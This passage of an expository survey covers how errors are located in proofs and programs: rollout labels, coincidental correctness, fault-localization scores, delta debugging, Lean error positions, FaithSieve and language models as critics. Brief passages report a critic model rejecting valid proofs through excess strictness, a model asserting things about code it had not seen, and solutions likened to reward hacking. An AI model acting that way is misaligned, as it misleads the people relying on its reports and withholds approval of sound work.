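The ranking reversed when the task was to choose the best of eight solutions, judged by the final answer. The model trained on the 860,000 solutions with rollout labels averaged 65.9%, compared with 65.3% for the judge's labels and 64.9% for the human ones. These differences are small, and a majority vote did slightly better than all three, at 66.2%. The order still makes sense, because ignoring a harmless error doesn't hurt a scorer when only the final answer counts.

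More computing power does not solve the problem. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* found that hard labels agreed with human ones on only 61% to 67% of steps. Labels from the largest rollout model, with 32 billion parameters, agreed on 63%, less than those from a specialised mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. A stronger model is more likely to finish correctly after a difficult but correct step, but it is also better at repairing a false one.

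One remedy is to have a judge read the successful rollouts and discount any that explicitly corrected the step. With the best combination of models, this raised agreement to 71%. It does not help when a step is correct but no rollout from it succeeds. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues instead kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and a judge agreed on the location of the error. This discarded about 60% of the data, and a model trained on the rest did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

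### Whether to report a harmless error

Someone who wants to use the theorem about n³ − n has little reason to care about step 2, because the theorem is true and the repair takes one line. A referee with limited time may also prefer a report that begins with the missing existence proof in the circle argument and leaves out the sign convention. Fixing a mistake that had no effect on an agent's failure will not make its next run succeed.

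Critics that look for small faults can also reject good proofs. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*, 94 of them because it was too strict, for instance about conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation. These cases only partly support ignoring harmless errors, because the experts had found no errors in the proofs, not even recoverable ones. But a critic that reports every small fault has to distinguish a small fault from no fault at all, and GPT-5.5 failed to do that here.

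The strongest reason to report harmless errors is that they are harmless only for a particular conclusion. A reader who takes step 3 from the proof about n³ − n and uses it elsewhere will wrongly believe that 16 divides (n − 1)(n + 1) for every odd n. Mathematicians often reuse a lemma or technique from a paper without needing its main theorem. A harmless error can also be evidence that the prover reasons unreliably. A model that counts eigenvalues correctly by relying on a false symmetry may get the next problem wrong. Yeadon and colleagues compare such solutions to reward hacking, because in both an acceptable result hides an unsound process.

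A critic that leaves out harmless errors also has to decide which errors are harmless. It has to find each error, work out what depends on it and look for a repair, and a mistake at any of these points could hide a fatal flaw. Reporting the first error and the first fatal error separately avoids that risk, but it takes more work because an annotator who finds a slip in step 5 has to keep reading to step 9. Experts may still disagree about which repairs count as small.

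## Finding faults in software, where the failure is known first

A programmer often learns that a program is wrong long before learning why. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one, so a failing test shows in seconds that the program is wrong. Most of the work is finding the line to change. Someone who checks a proof usually has no such signal and must look for an error to judge whether the proof is wrong.

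### Faults, infected states and failures

Testers have separate words for three things that people tend to call a bug:

- A fault is a mistake in the text of the program.
- An infected state is a set of stored values that the fault has made wrong while the program runs.
- A failure is wrong behaviour that someone can observe, such as wrong output.

A fault can stay in a program for years without causing a failure. *PIE* (Voas, 1992) introduced a way to estimate how likely this is. For a fault to cause a failure, the program has to execute it, the execution has to infect the program's state, and the infection has to propagate to the output. (PIE stands for propagation, infection and execution.) Suppose a test executes a faulty line with probability 0.5, an execution infects the state with probability 0.4, and an infection reaches the output with probability 0.25. Then the test fails with probability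 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05, or one time in 20.

*Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the first two conditions with a program that finds the median of three numbers x, y and z. One line assigns y to the result when it should assign x. For the input 2, 1, 3, the program returns 1 instead of 2. For 5, 3, 4, it never reaches the faulty line. For 3, 3, 5, it runs that line, but x and y are equal, so the state stays correct.

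An infection can also disappear before it reaches the output. If a program wrongly computes 4 instead of 3, but later checks only whether the number is at least 3, the output will be right.

A test that passes even though it executes a fault is coincidentally correct. Abou Assi and colleagues call the coincidental correctness weak if the program's state stayed correct, and strong if the fault made the state incorrect, or "infected" it. The proof about n³ − n resembles the strong kind. Step 2 is the fault and the false step 3 is the infected state, but step 4 needs only divisibility by 8, so the mistake does not affect the theorem.

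The team wrote checks for 395 real faults in six Java libraries to count such tests. For every failing test, they found 38.1 strongly and 60.5 weakly coincidentally correct tests. Without one library, Closure, the ratios fall to 7.2 and 8.3. Even then, a programmer who assumes that a passing test has avoided the fault will often be wrong.

### Ranking lines by suspicion

Spectrum-based fault localization looks for lines that run often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones. According to *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?* (2026), the tool Tarantula implemented this idea in 2002 by colouring each line by its suspiciousness score. Later researchers mostly changed the scoring formula, and one they borrowed from molecular biology, Ochiai, was more accurate on several benchmarks.

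Let F and P be the total numbers of failing and passing tests, and let f and p be the numbers of failing and passing tests that run a given line. The scores are:

- Tarantula = (f/F) ÷ (f/F + p/P)
- Ochiai = f ÷ √(F × (f + p))

Tarantula and Ochiai both give a score of 1 to a line that runs in every failing test and no passing test. If a line runs in only one of two failing tests and no passing test, Tarantula still gives it 1, but Ochiai gives it 0.71 because the line cannot explain the other failure.

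Suppose an online shop takes 10% off orders with a discount code and then adds a delivery fee if the discounted total is below €50. By mistake, line 12 takes off 20%. Line 30 adds the fee. Ten tests check only whether the shop charges a fee:

| Tests | Runs line 12? | Runs line 30? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders of €58 and €60 with a code | yes | yes | both fail |
| Orders of €100 and €200 with a code | yes | no | both pass |
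| An order of €30 with a code | yes | yes | passes |
| Five orders of at least €50 without a code | no | no | all pass |

The €60 order should cost €54 and have no fee, but line 12 reduces it to €48, so line 30 adds one. The scores of the two lines are:

| Line | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Ochiai | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, the fault | 2 of 2 | 3 of 8 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
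| 30, where the symptom appears | 2 of 2 | 1 of 8 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Both formulas rank the symptom above the fault. The three discounted orders that pass lower line 12's score. Their totals are also wrong, but not by enough to change whether a fee is due, so all three tests are coincidentally correct.

Discarding those three tests raises both lines' scores to 1, so they tie. Counting them as failures works better with Ochiai, which then scores line 12 at 1 and line 30 at 0.77, while Tarantula still ties the two. But Abou Assi and colleagues chose which passing tests to reclassify by using the location of each fault and its repair, which a programmer who is still searching doesn't have. *Kernel-based Detection of Coincidentally Correct Test Cases to Improve Fault Localization Effectiveness* (2018) is one attempt to detect such tests automatically.

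A simpler remedy here is to test the discounted total as well as the fee. All five discounted orders then fail, which gives the same scores as reclassifying the three tests. Checking an intermediate value exposes an infection before later lines can hide it, much as checking the steps of a solution exposes errors that leave the final answer right.

### Several repairs, several locations

Changing 20% to 10% on line 12 makes all ten tests pass. Leaving line 12 alone and lowering the limit for the delivery fee to €45 also makes them pass, because the two failing orders come to €46.40 and €48. The second repair is wrong because it exempts a €47 order without a code from the fee, but no test includes such an order.

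Even a perfect set of tests sometimes cannot determine where a fault is. Suppose one function returns a length in metres and the function that uses it expects feet. A programmer can make the program behave correctly by converting the value in either function. If the fault is the place that needs changing, this program has two candidate faults, and its behaviour gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Documentation of which unit the programmer intended might resolve the question. The same difficulty affects decisive errors, which also depend on an imagined correction.

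Benchmarks usually define a fault's location as the lines that the original developers changed. *Active-SWE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) scores coding agents both on whether they edit those places and on whether their repaired programs pass the tests. Some repairs passed the tests without matching the reference location, so a score for location alone would count them as misses.

### Shrinking the input and searching the history

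Other methods run the program again on altered inputs or in older versions. Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller developed, automatically cuts down an input that makes a program fail. Suppose a program crashes on an eight-line file, and it does so only when lines 3 and 6 are both present. The procedure tries the two halves, then smaller pieces, then the file with one piece removed, and keeps any shorter version that still crashes:

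| Lines in the file | Result |
|---|---|
| 1–4 alone, or 5–8 alone | no crash |
| 3–8 | crash |
| 3–6 | crash |
| 3, 5 and 6 | crash |
| 3 and 6 | crash |
| 3 alone, or 6 alone | no crash |

The procedure stops when removing any single remaining line prevents the crash. A smaller file that it never tried may still cause the crash. The procedure shows which lines of the input matter, not where the fault in the program is. The programmer still has to find that, but following two lines through the code is much easier than following eight thousand.

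The same procedure works on a list of changes to the program. If yesterday's version passed a test and today's fails, delta debugging can look for a small set of changes that causes the failure.

Version bisection is the simpler method when the changes have a fixed order. It applies the same binary search used on proof prefixes to the versions between one that passes and a later one that fails, with a reliable program replacing the fallible critic. Ten tests are enough for 1,000 changes. Tests that fail at random can again mislead the search, as can versions that do not run.

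The change that bisection finds may not contain the fault. Suppose the shop originally charged the delivery fee only below €20, and raised the limit to €50 long after someone wrote the faulty line 12. The test with the €60 order passed under the old limit and fails under the new one, so bisection will find the change to the limit, although the new limit is correct and the fault is in line 12.

Tracing a known bug fix back through the history has similar problems. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, found the last earlier change to the lines that a bug fix altered. That change may be only a harmless reorganisation of the code, so they had a language model check whether it had really introduced the bug. Only 736 of 1,168 candidate pairs passed this check.

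### Where a compiler notices a mistake

A compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, accepts or rejects code without any tests. It first parses the code, working out its grammatical structure. Reading from left to right, a parser detects an error only when no valid program could begin with the text read so far, which can be well after the programmer's mistake. For example, if a programmer forgets a closing brace near the top of a file, the parser may not detect the error until the file ends, because the text before that point could still begin a valid program.

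In the Java declaration `int x y;`, for example, the parser can accept `int x` but not the `y` that follows. *Don't Panic! Better, Fewer, Syntax Errors for LR Parsers* (Diekmann and Tratt, 2018) lists three possible one-token repairs, which are to delete `y`, insert a comma before it, or insert an equals sign before it. The standard Java compiler instead assumes that a semicolon is missing after `x`. It then treats `y;` as a separate statement, which is invalid, and prints a second error message for the same mistake.

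Many parsers recover from an error by "panic mode", in which they skip text until they can continue. This can produce a long cascade of messages, and Diekmann and Tratt say that programmers soon learn to trust only the location of the first. Their method finds all the smallest repairs and continues with one that lets the parser get furthest. On 200,000 invalid Java programs, it reported about 436,000 error locations, compared with about 982,000 for panic mode, or roughly 2.2 per program instead of 4.9. Choosing the repair that got least far increased the number of reported errors by 32%. A parser that assumes a repair and checks the rest of the program on that basis works much like an examiner giving follow-through marks, and a bad guess about the repair makes the later judgments unreliable.

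Type errors are harder to locate because the text is grammatical but two parts of it conflict. A type is a kind of value, such as an integer or a list. *Learning to Blame* (2017) describes how the compiler for the language OCaml collects constraints on types as it goes through a program and reports an error at the first inconsistency. In its example, one line contains an empty list, `[]`, where the next line's `+` needs a number. Changing `[]` to 0 would remove the error, as would replacing `+` with an operation on lists. A reader can guess which the programmer meant, but the typing rules don't determine it.

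The conflict can also involve lines that are far apart. In an example from *On Practical SMT-Based Type Error Localization* (2015), a function expects a number but receives the text "1", and the compiler reports the text as the error. The programmer may instead have forgotten to convert the text to a number inside the function, as the next line does for another value. The mistake could also be in an earlier definition.

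Researchers often judge a type-error tool by whether it points to the code the programmer later changed. *Modernizing SMT-Based Type Error Localization* (2024) describes a flaw in this method, found when comparing a tool called Tyro with the OCaml compiler on students' programs. In 113 programs, the students' changes matched the compiler's location and not Tyro's. In about 70% of a sample of these, the real mistake was in a badly written test case, and the students had followed the compiler's wrong advice. Treating their changes as the correct answers therefore biased the comparison towards the compiler, which they had been using. Proof annotators who see a critic's report before marking the first error could introduce the same bias.

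### Whether a location helps the programmer

Most research on fault localization measures how near the top of a list the faulty line appears, on the assumption that a programmer will read down the list and recognise the fault on reaching it. Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, tested this assumption with graduate students, who had 30 minutes for each of two debugging tasks. One task involved a fault in Tetris that made square blocks rise when the player rotated them, and the other involved a fault in NanoXML, a library for reading XML files. Some students had a list of lines ranked by Tarantula, and the others used only ordinary debugging tools.

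In the main experiment, with 24 students, the list made no significant difference to the average time on either task. Among the students who solved both tasks, those with the list finished Tetris in 8 minutes 51 seconds on average and those without it in 14 minutes 28 seconds, a significant difference. The list did not help these students with the harder task.

Parnin and Orso then tested ten more students and changed the ranking for some of them. They moved the faulty line in NanoXML up from position 83 to 16 and the one in Tetris down from 7 to 35. Neither change had a significant effect. Four students made up for the worse Tetris ranking by opening the third-ranked line, which was in the same function as the fault. A near miss can therefore help a person even though it scores nothing under exact localization.

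The students rarely recognised the fault on sight. Of the ten who clicked on the faulty line and left usable records, only one stopped using the list there. The others kept using it for another ten minutes on average. Many students asked for an explanation of why a line was on the list, or for the values it had produced in the failing run.

The list may also have helped students correct the actual fault. Several students without it got rid of the Tetris failure by changing the code that calculates rotations, although the fault was a wrong setting for the number of orientations a square has. None of the students who used the list to fix the fault did this. The study was small, with two faults and no professional developers working on their own code, so it is better evidence against the assumption of instant recognition than for any estimate of how much time a good tool could save.

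### Language models at detecting and locating faults

Language models can look for faults in code without running tests. Several studies, mostly of vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker can exploit), have measured separately whether a model correctly judges if code is faulty and whether it finds the right cause.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, gave ten models 114 vulnerable pieces of code and their repaired versions. In 30.3% of the cases with a correct verdict, the model's account of the cause did not match the real one. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but attributed the vulnerability to a call to `sprintf`, which writes text to memory. The fault was a call to `strncpy`, which copies text, and the model described that call as good practice. Three of the stronger models had F1 scores of around 60–65% for verdicts, but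 only about 29–50% when a correct verdict on vulnerable code also needed the right cause.

Newer models have the same weakness, at least on one type of fault. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 64 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, where the fault was using memory the program had already released. GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but named the right type of vulnerability in only 16% of the vulnerable functions. It also classified both versions as vulnerable in 44% of the pairs. The model was given only part of each program, and in many cases its answers included claims about code it had not seen.

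Locating a fault is easier with a description of the failure. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) tested four models on the Java libraries that Abou Assi and colleagues had studied. Without a bug report, the best score for naming exactly the right lines in at least one of ten attempts was 5.83%. All four models improved when given a report. *XAgent* (2026), an agent that starts from a reported issue, had an F1 score of 86.6% for finding the files to change and 72.8% for the functions.

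The best evidence on the value of each kind of information comes from Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-sweep*. They gave agents 100 software projects containing 4,068 known bugs and asked them to find and fix as many as possible. The best agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7%. On 20 of the projects, with 684 bugs, the researchers then added hints:

| What the agent receives | GPT-5.6 Sol fixes | GPT-5.6 Luna fixes |
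|---|---|---|
| No information | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Names of the files to change | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Line numbers to change | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Line numbers, with a separate run for each bug | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| Bug reports | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Bug reports and line numbers | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| Both, with a separate run for each bug | 87.3% | 82.9% |

Lieret and colleagues conclude that finding a bug is much harder than repairing it. The table also shows that a location helps much less than a description. Even when given the exact lines and only one bug to repair, the stronger model succeeded 39% of the time, and a bug report raised this to 87%. An agent that knows only where to look still has to work out what the program was supposed to do there. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a bug report describes the behaviour that the hidden tests check, and an agent without one could repair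 a different problem in the same lines and fail those tests.

Reducing the amount of code to search helps a lot. Li and colleagues had an agent look for ten recorded bugs in each of two projects. It fixed none when asked to review a whole project, but fixed two in one project and one in the other when it reviewed a few files at a time. The agents that Yang, He and colleagues tested reviewed a single proposed change to a project, typically about 190 lines, and were not told whether it contained a bug. The best agent described the known bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. This score, which measures detection and location together, is far higher than the results for whole projects. But every change in the test contained a bug, so the score does not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a sound change.

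A model may also be able to learn to locate errors without labels that give their positions. In *Where's the Bug?*, Stein, Wayne and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small addition that reads a language model's internal signals, without such labels. Across eight datasets, its first guess was 34.6% more accurate than that of the strongest alternative. The model that Jia and colleagues trained on verdicts also had no location labels, but its alarms shifted to the end of the solution. Whether a model learns to locate errors from weak labels therefore seems to depend on how the training connects the verdict to the parts of the text.

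### A proof has no test suite

The distinction between fault, infection and failure fits proofs well. A first error (the fault) can lead to inherited errors (the infection), which may or may not make the theorem false (the failure). As in software, there can also be more than one place to fix a fault. If two definitions in a paper are inconsistent, like two parts of a program that use metres and feet, an author can change either one.

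Suspiciousness scores are much harder to transfer to proofs. They depend on different tests running different lines, but the proof about n³ − n uses all six steps for every odd n, so every step would get the same counts. There would also be no failing tests, because the theorem is true. The scores are more promising for a proof by cases. Suppose a proof has a separate case for each remainder on division by 4, and the claimed theorem turns out to be false for 3, 7 and 11. A reader would sensibly start with the case for remainder 3, although the mistake could also be in a lemma whose error affects only this case.

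A reader can still test a single step on an example, such as n = 3 in step 2. This is like checking the discounted total in the shop. But no example will reveal a missing reason, such as the one missing from the proof about the circle.

The biggest practical difference is that a repaired program is easier to recheck than a repaired written proof. A programmer who changes line 12 can rerun all ten tests with almost no effort, and delta debugging may rerun a program hundreds of times. After someone replaces step 2 of an ordinary written proof, a person or a critic has to judge the argument again and may make a new mistake. Only formal proofs can be rechecked as easily as programs, because a proof checker can give a new verdict after every change.

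## Proof assistants and the place where checking stops

When Lean rejects a proof, it also reports a position in the text. The verdict is more dependable than the position. A small kernel gives the verdict after checking the whole argument, whereas the position usually marks only where Lean could not continue.

### From tactics to a verdict

The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes the stages Lean uses to process a proof. A parser turns the text into a syntax tree. Elaboration then runs the tactics and translates the proof into Lean's much simpler core language. It also logs errors and warnings, and links each piece of the user's text to the state of the proof at that point. Finally, the kernel checks the translated proof. The kernel is small enough that independent versions exist in Rust and in Lean itself, so programmers can compare their results.

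During elaboration, Lean keeps a list of goals, each made up of a statement to prove and the assumptions available for proving it. As the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs* explains, a tactic either succeeds, possibly leaving new goals, or fails because it cannot make progress. The proof is complete when no goals remain. In a formal proof that 24 divides n³ − n for odd n, the goals might change like this:

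| Tactic | Goals that remain |
|---|---|
| (start) | 24 divides n³ − n |
| split 24 into the coprime factors 8 and 3 | 8 divides n³ − n; 3 divides n³ − n |
| apply a lemma about consecutive even numbers | 3 divides n³ − n |
| apply a lemma about three consecutive integers | none |

### Errors that appear after the mistake

Suppose the author of this proof means to state in a lemma that 8 divides (n − 1)(n + 1), but writes 4 instead of 8:

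| Part of the file | Statement | Lean's response |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma A | if n is odd, 4 divides (n − 1)(n + 1) | accepts it |
| Lemma B | 3 divides (n − 1)n(n + 1) | accepts it |
| Theorem, line 1 | 4 divides n³ − n, by Lemma A | accepts it |
| Theorem, line 2 | 3 divides n³ − n, by Lemma B | accepts it |
| Theorem, line 3 | so 24 divides n³ − n | reports an error |

The error message is correct, because divisibility by 4 and 3 gives only divisibility by 12. Line 3 is also the first error by the usual definition, since everything before it is true and has a valid proof. But the author's mistake is in Lemma A, which could be hundreds of lines earlier or in another file, and working on line 3 alone won't fix it. The file could also be made consistent by keeping Lemma A and claiming only divisibility by 12. Which repair is right depends only on what the author intended, as it did for the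 functions with mismatched metres and feet.

A correct tactic can also leave a goal that can't be proved. To prove that 24 divides n³ − n for odd n, it is enough to prove that 48 does, so Lean accepts a tactic that replaces the first goal with the second. The new goal is false for n = 3, so no later tactics can complete the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *The Tactic Language* notes that each tactic normally runs in the state left by the previous one. Lean will therefore report an error at some later tactic, although the mistake was replacing the goal.

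In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) use Lean's error positions as training rewards. They call a tactic locally sound if Lean reports no error for it, even if it doesn't help complete the proof. The tactic that introduced 48 is locally sound in this sense.

### Proofs that fail without a failing tactic

Lean can accept every tactic and still reject the proof because a goal is left open. For example, the earlier proof that n² ≥ n for every integer n left out n = 0. If someone splits the problem into three cases in Lean and proves only the other two, no tactic fails, but Lean reports the unsolved goal n² ≥ n with the assumption n = 0. The message shows what is missing, so it does not need to assign the omission to a step.

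An author can also leave a gap on purpose by writing `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean then prints a warning and lets the author continue. An author could do this for the false claim in the original proof, that 4 divides both n − 1 and n + 1 when n is odd. According to Lean's guide to validating proofs, the editor still puts a double check mark beside a theorem that depends on an unfinished lemma. The check mark means little if the lemma is false, since a false assumption can be used to prove false statements such as 2 = 5, which Lean's manual derives in a single line.

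The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. If the list includes `sorryAx`, the theorem or something it depends on is incomplete, but the list does not show which part is unfinished.

The kernel can also reject a proof term after the tactics that produced it have reported success, as an older Lean manual notes. The fault may then be in a tactic's code, which the person who wrote the proof may never have read, and they may get only a confusing error message.

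### Why a formal prover can miss an informal mistake

Lean could in principle check an ordinary written proof one step at a time, with a language model translating each step into Lean. Wang and colleagues, whose system FaithSieve does this, describe two ways a successful Lean proof can give false reassurance.

They call the first a locality mismatch. Suppose a text derives b from a, and then c from b. A strong prover may establish directly that a implies c, which says nothing about whether a implies b. In the proof about n³ − n:

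- a is "n is odd"
- b is "4 divides both n − 1 and n + 1"
- c is "8 divides n³ − n"

It is true that a implies c and that b implies c, and Lean can verify a proof of the first. But a does not imply b, and a system that uses Lean only to check whether a implies c will never find that error. A better prover makes this problem worse because it can fill larger gaps without using the text's own argument.

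The second is a semantic mismatch, in which the formal statement differs from the one in the text. A translator might write step 2 as "4 divides n − 1 or n + 1" when the text says "and". Lean would accept a proof of the "or" version, because it is true for every odd n. Other translations drop an assumption, reverse an implication or add a condition that makes the claim easier.

### How FaithSieve chooses a step

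FaithSieve tries to prevent both mismatches:

1. A language model splits each step into smaller ones. Its instructions forbid it to correct mistakes or to drop decisive words such as "only" and "unique".
2. The model records the assumptions and goal before and after each small step, in imitation of Lean's proof states.
3. It gives each small step a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system takes the earliest one scoring above 0.6 and up to six before it, in case the error began earlier.
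4. The model turns each selected step into explicit claims to check, such as "this new fact follows from the assumptions" or "these cases cover everything". It must check a new fact before using it as a premise.
5. A calculator checks purely numerical claims. For the others, the model writes a Lean statement, and a semantic checker compares it with the original claim.
6. If the Lean statement passes, the system tries to prove either the claim or its negation, depending on which looks likelier. If it finds no proof within ten minutes, the result is inconclusive and does not count as evidence of an error.
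7. The system maps the results back to the original steps and reports the earliest one with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, the language model decides from all the evidence.

The semantic checker in point 5 is also a language model. Its score combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

faithfulness = √(premise score × conclusion score) × overall score

In the translation with "or" in place of "and", the premise "n is odd" is unchanged, so it scores 1. If the conclusion scores 0.25 and the overall score is 0.8, the faithfulness is √0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4. A changed conclusion or a reversed implication is also enough to block the statement, however high the average.

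Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on 350 olympiad-style proofs and 200 university-level ones, all written by GPT-4o, with errors labelled by experts. They compared it with direct judging, in which the same model reads the whole proof and names the first error:

| Model and method | Olympiad: exact / verdict | University: exact / verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 72.29% / 88.29% | 75.0% / 87.0% |
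| GPT-5.4, FaithSieve | 81.43% / 93.71% | 84.5% / 92.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, direct | 53.71% / 76.00% | 61.0% / 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, FaithSieve | 74.00% / 89.14% | 69.5% / 78.5% |

The exact score here also counts valid proofs that the system accepts, so it is higher than exact localization, which covers only faulty proofs. The published counts for GPT-5.4 allow the two to be separated:

| Result with GPT-5.4 | Olympiad: direct → FaithSieve | University: direct → FaithSieve |
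|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs accepted | 120 → 139 of 153 | 108 → 121 of 130 |
| Faulty proofs rejected | 189 → 189 of 197 | 66 → 64 of 70 |
| Faulty proofs with the right step named | 133 → 146 of 197 | 42 → 48 of 70 |

More than half of FaithSieve's gain over direct judging came from raising fewer false alarms, and the rest came from naming the right step more often. It detected no more faulty proofs than direct judging did. Exact localization rose from 68% to 74% on the olympiad proofs and from 60% to 69% on the university ones. In 43 of the 65 olympiad proofs that FaithSieve still got wrong, it correctly rejected the proof but named the wrong step.

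### When formal evidence makes the answer worse

Formal evidence helped only when the system filtered it. On the olympiad proofs, GPT-5.4 reached 73.43% exact accuracy when it reviewed the small steps in words, without Lean or the calculator. With formal evidence but a loosened semantic filter, it reached 70.86%, lower than both that score and direct judging. A formal proof of the wrong statement is harmful because the system treats it as strong evidence.

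The filter is fallible. Two experts reviewed 135 Lean statements and found that 20 did not faithfully express the original claim. The filter had accepted 13 of those 20, including some with added assumptions and some that were trivially true. In this sample, about one in nine of the statements that passed the filter were unfaithful.

FaithSieve also uses far more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than direct judgment. With GPT-5.4, it used about 125,000 per problem, compared with about 900. Giving direct judgment more tokens does not seem to make it perform as well. On 200 tasks from an older benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B judged each solution 241 times, using roughly as many tokens as FaithSieve, and took the most common answer. It scored 51.0%, no better than with a single judgment, while FaithSieve scored 61.0%. On 90 of the tasks, all 241 judgments were identical, so voting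 could not change the answer.

### Borrowing the discipline without the proof checker

Much research mathematics is hard to write in Lean because the libraries lack the necessary definitions. Some researchers therefore imitate formal checking in ordinary language. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, has an AI agent expand each step into a detailed derivation that keeps the original line of reasoning. For each step, the agent must separate what comes from the proof, what comes from outside theorems and what is routine. It then gives the step one of three labels:

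- **Verified:** the expanded derivation is complete, and every outside theorem has a proof or a precise source.
- **Flawed:** the agent can exhibit a specific fault, such as a false statement or an invalid inference, and confirms it on a second look.
- **Open:** neither of these applies.

The agent accepts a proof only when it has verified every step. It rejects the proof after confirming a flaw, or after five consecutive attempts to continue have failed to make progress. In the second case, the place where checking stopped may or may not be where the proof is wrong.

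Sun tested the agent on 21 AI-written proofs of problems from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute questions from their own research. For a flawed proof, a correct verdict counted only if the method also identified an offending step. The figures are averages over three trials:

| Method | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Flawed proofs caught, of 10 | Total, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
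| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The agent accepted no flawed proofs, but it judged no more proofs correctly than plain sentence-by-sentence reading did. It rejected three valid proofs because they relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. In one, it did not assume that a group was linear, as researchers in that field do. Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked only to find flaws or nontrivial gaps, judged all 21 proofs correctly. Sun suspects that the model's training included discussions of these public problems. That is possible, but there is still little evidence that the more elaborate method is necessary.

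Barkallah and colleagues tested their modular method, Pseudo-Formalization, on more material. It also relies on a translation that may be unfaithful, so the model can compare its modules with the original text and repair discrepancies. The team ran each method up to eight times and combined the reported errors:

- On 200 competition proofs, Pseudo-Formalization and direct judging both found around 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but Pseudo-Formalization flagged 28% fewer sound steps per proof.
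- On 100 research papers with 109 errors that the authors had later disclosed, it found more of them than direct judging did. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40%.
- On 16 First Proof solutions with 24 errors that referees had identified, it found 66% in one run, compared with 54% for direct judging. About three-quarters of the errors that each method reported were real.

The last comparison was the most demanding of the three because it required the right reason as well as the right place. However, the gap between 66% and 54% is only about three of the 24 errors. Some of the apparent false alarms in the papers may be real mistakes that the authors never mentioned. The gains in finding errors are consistent enough to suggest that dividing a proof into modules helps. The gains were less clear for verdicts on the competition proofs, where Pseudo-Formalization caught more faulty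 proofs but did not always have better precision.

### What a rejected step is worth for repair

A precise error report is most useful if the writer can act on it. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) tested this in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, using proofs that two programs behave the same. Each claim in such a proof covers one fragment of each program and has the form "if the variables satisfy one relation before the fragments run, they satisfy another afterwards." A checker tests whether the claims fit together, and an automatic solver tests the claims that the model left unproved.

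One pair of programs draws a row of a fractal image, and both reset the variables x and y between pixels. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged the programs equivalent, but in its informal argument it wrongly claimed that x and y had the same values in both programs whenever the outer loop restarted. The first program resets them before that point and the second after it, so in one run the values there were (0, 0) in the first and (5, 0) in the second. That claim would fail at the loop in the structured format, where Opus instead supplied a more careful relation, with separate cases for the first pixel, the time between pixels and the end of the row. The checker accepted this relation.

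Five models attempted 200 pairs each. They gave the right verdict in 90.6% of the 1,000 attempts when they could argue freely, although every pair was equivalent, so a model could score 100% by always answering "equivalent". Only 56.4% of their first structured proofs passed. With feedback from the checker and solver, 79.7% passed. Recovery depended on why the first proof had failed:

| First failure | Later accepted |
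|---|---|
| The checker rejected a step | 125 of 159 (79%) |
| The checker could not read the proof | 126 of 170 (74%) |
| A claim failed its check | 35 of 61 (57%) |
| The proof reached the wrong conclusion | 17 of 46 (37%) |

The model was most likely to recover from a failure when a step had been rejected, which suggests that knowing the precise location of an error helps. But the feedback process also included corrections to unreadable proofs, requests to prove claims that the model had only assumed, and up to three complete proofs, of which the researchers kept the best. Some of the gain may come from the additional attempts. The types of failure also differ in how hard they are to fix, since a proof of the wrong conclusion may need a completely new plan.

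The counts in the table add up to 303 recovered proofs, but the total number of accepted proofs rose by only 233, so about 70 tasks whose first proof had passed ended without an accepted one. Wang, Miltner and Chen note that the workflow inserts new sub-proofs before checking them, so it can introduce errors.

Some failures resembled the Lean example with the 4 in Lemma A. In 542 first responses, the solver confirmed every claim the model had left unproved, but in 32 of these a connection between claims was false. Most often, the claim about one pair of fragments was true but too weak for the next pair. The checker can identify the false connection, but the author has to decide which of the two claims to change.

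A proof can also be accepted without a detailed argument from the model. In 38 of its 81 accepted first proofs, GPT-6 Luna derived nothing about the programs itself and left all the work to the solver. Such a proof contains none of the model's own steps, so if it failed, it would be hard to locate the error more precisely than "the proof is wrong".

### When the AI supplies a machine-checked proof

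Several major mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in late 2026 came with machine-checked versions. A formal proof that passes the checker has no wrong step, so readers do not need to search thousands of lines for one. They still need to know whether the formal theorem and its definitions express the intended result, because the checker does not report an error when a statement or definition means something other than what was intended.

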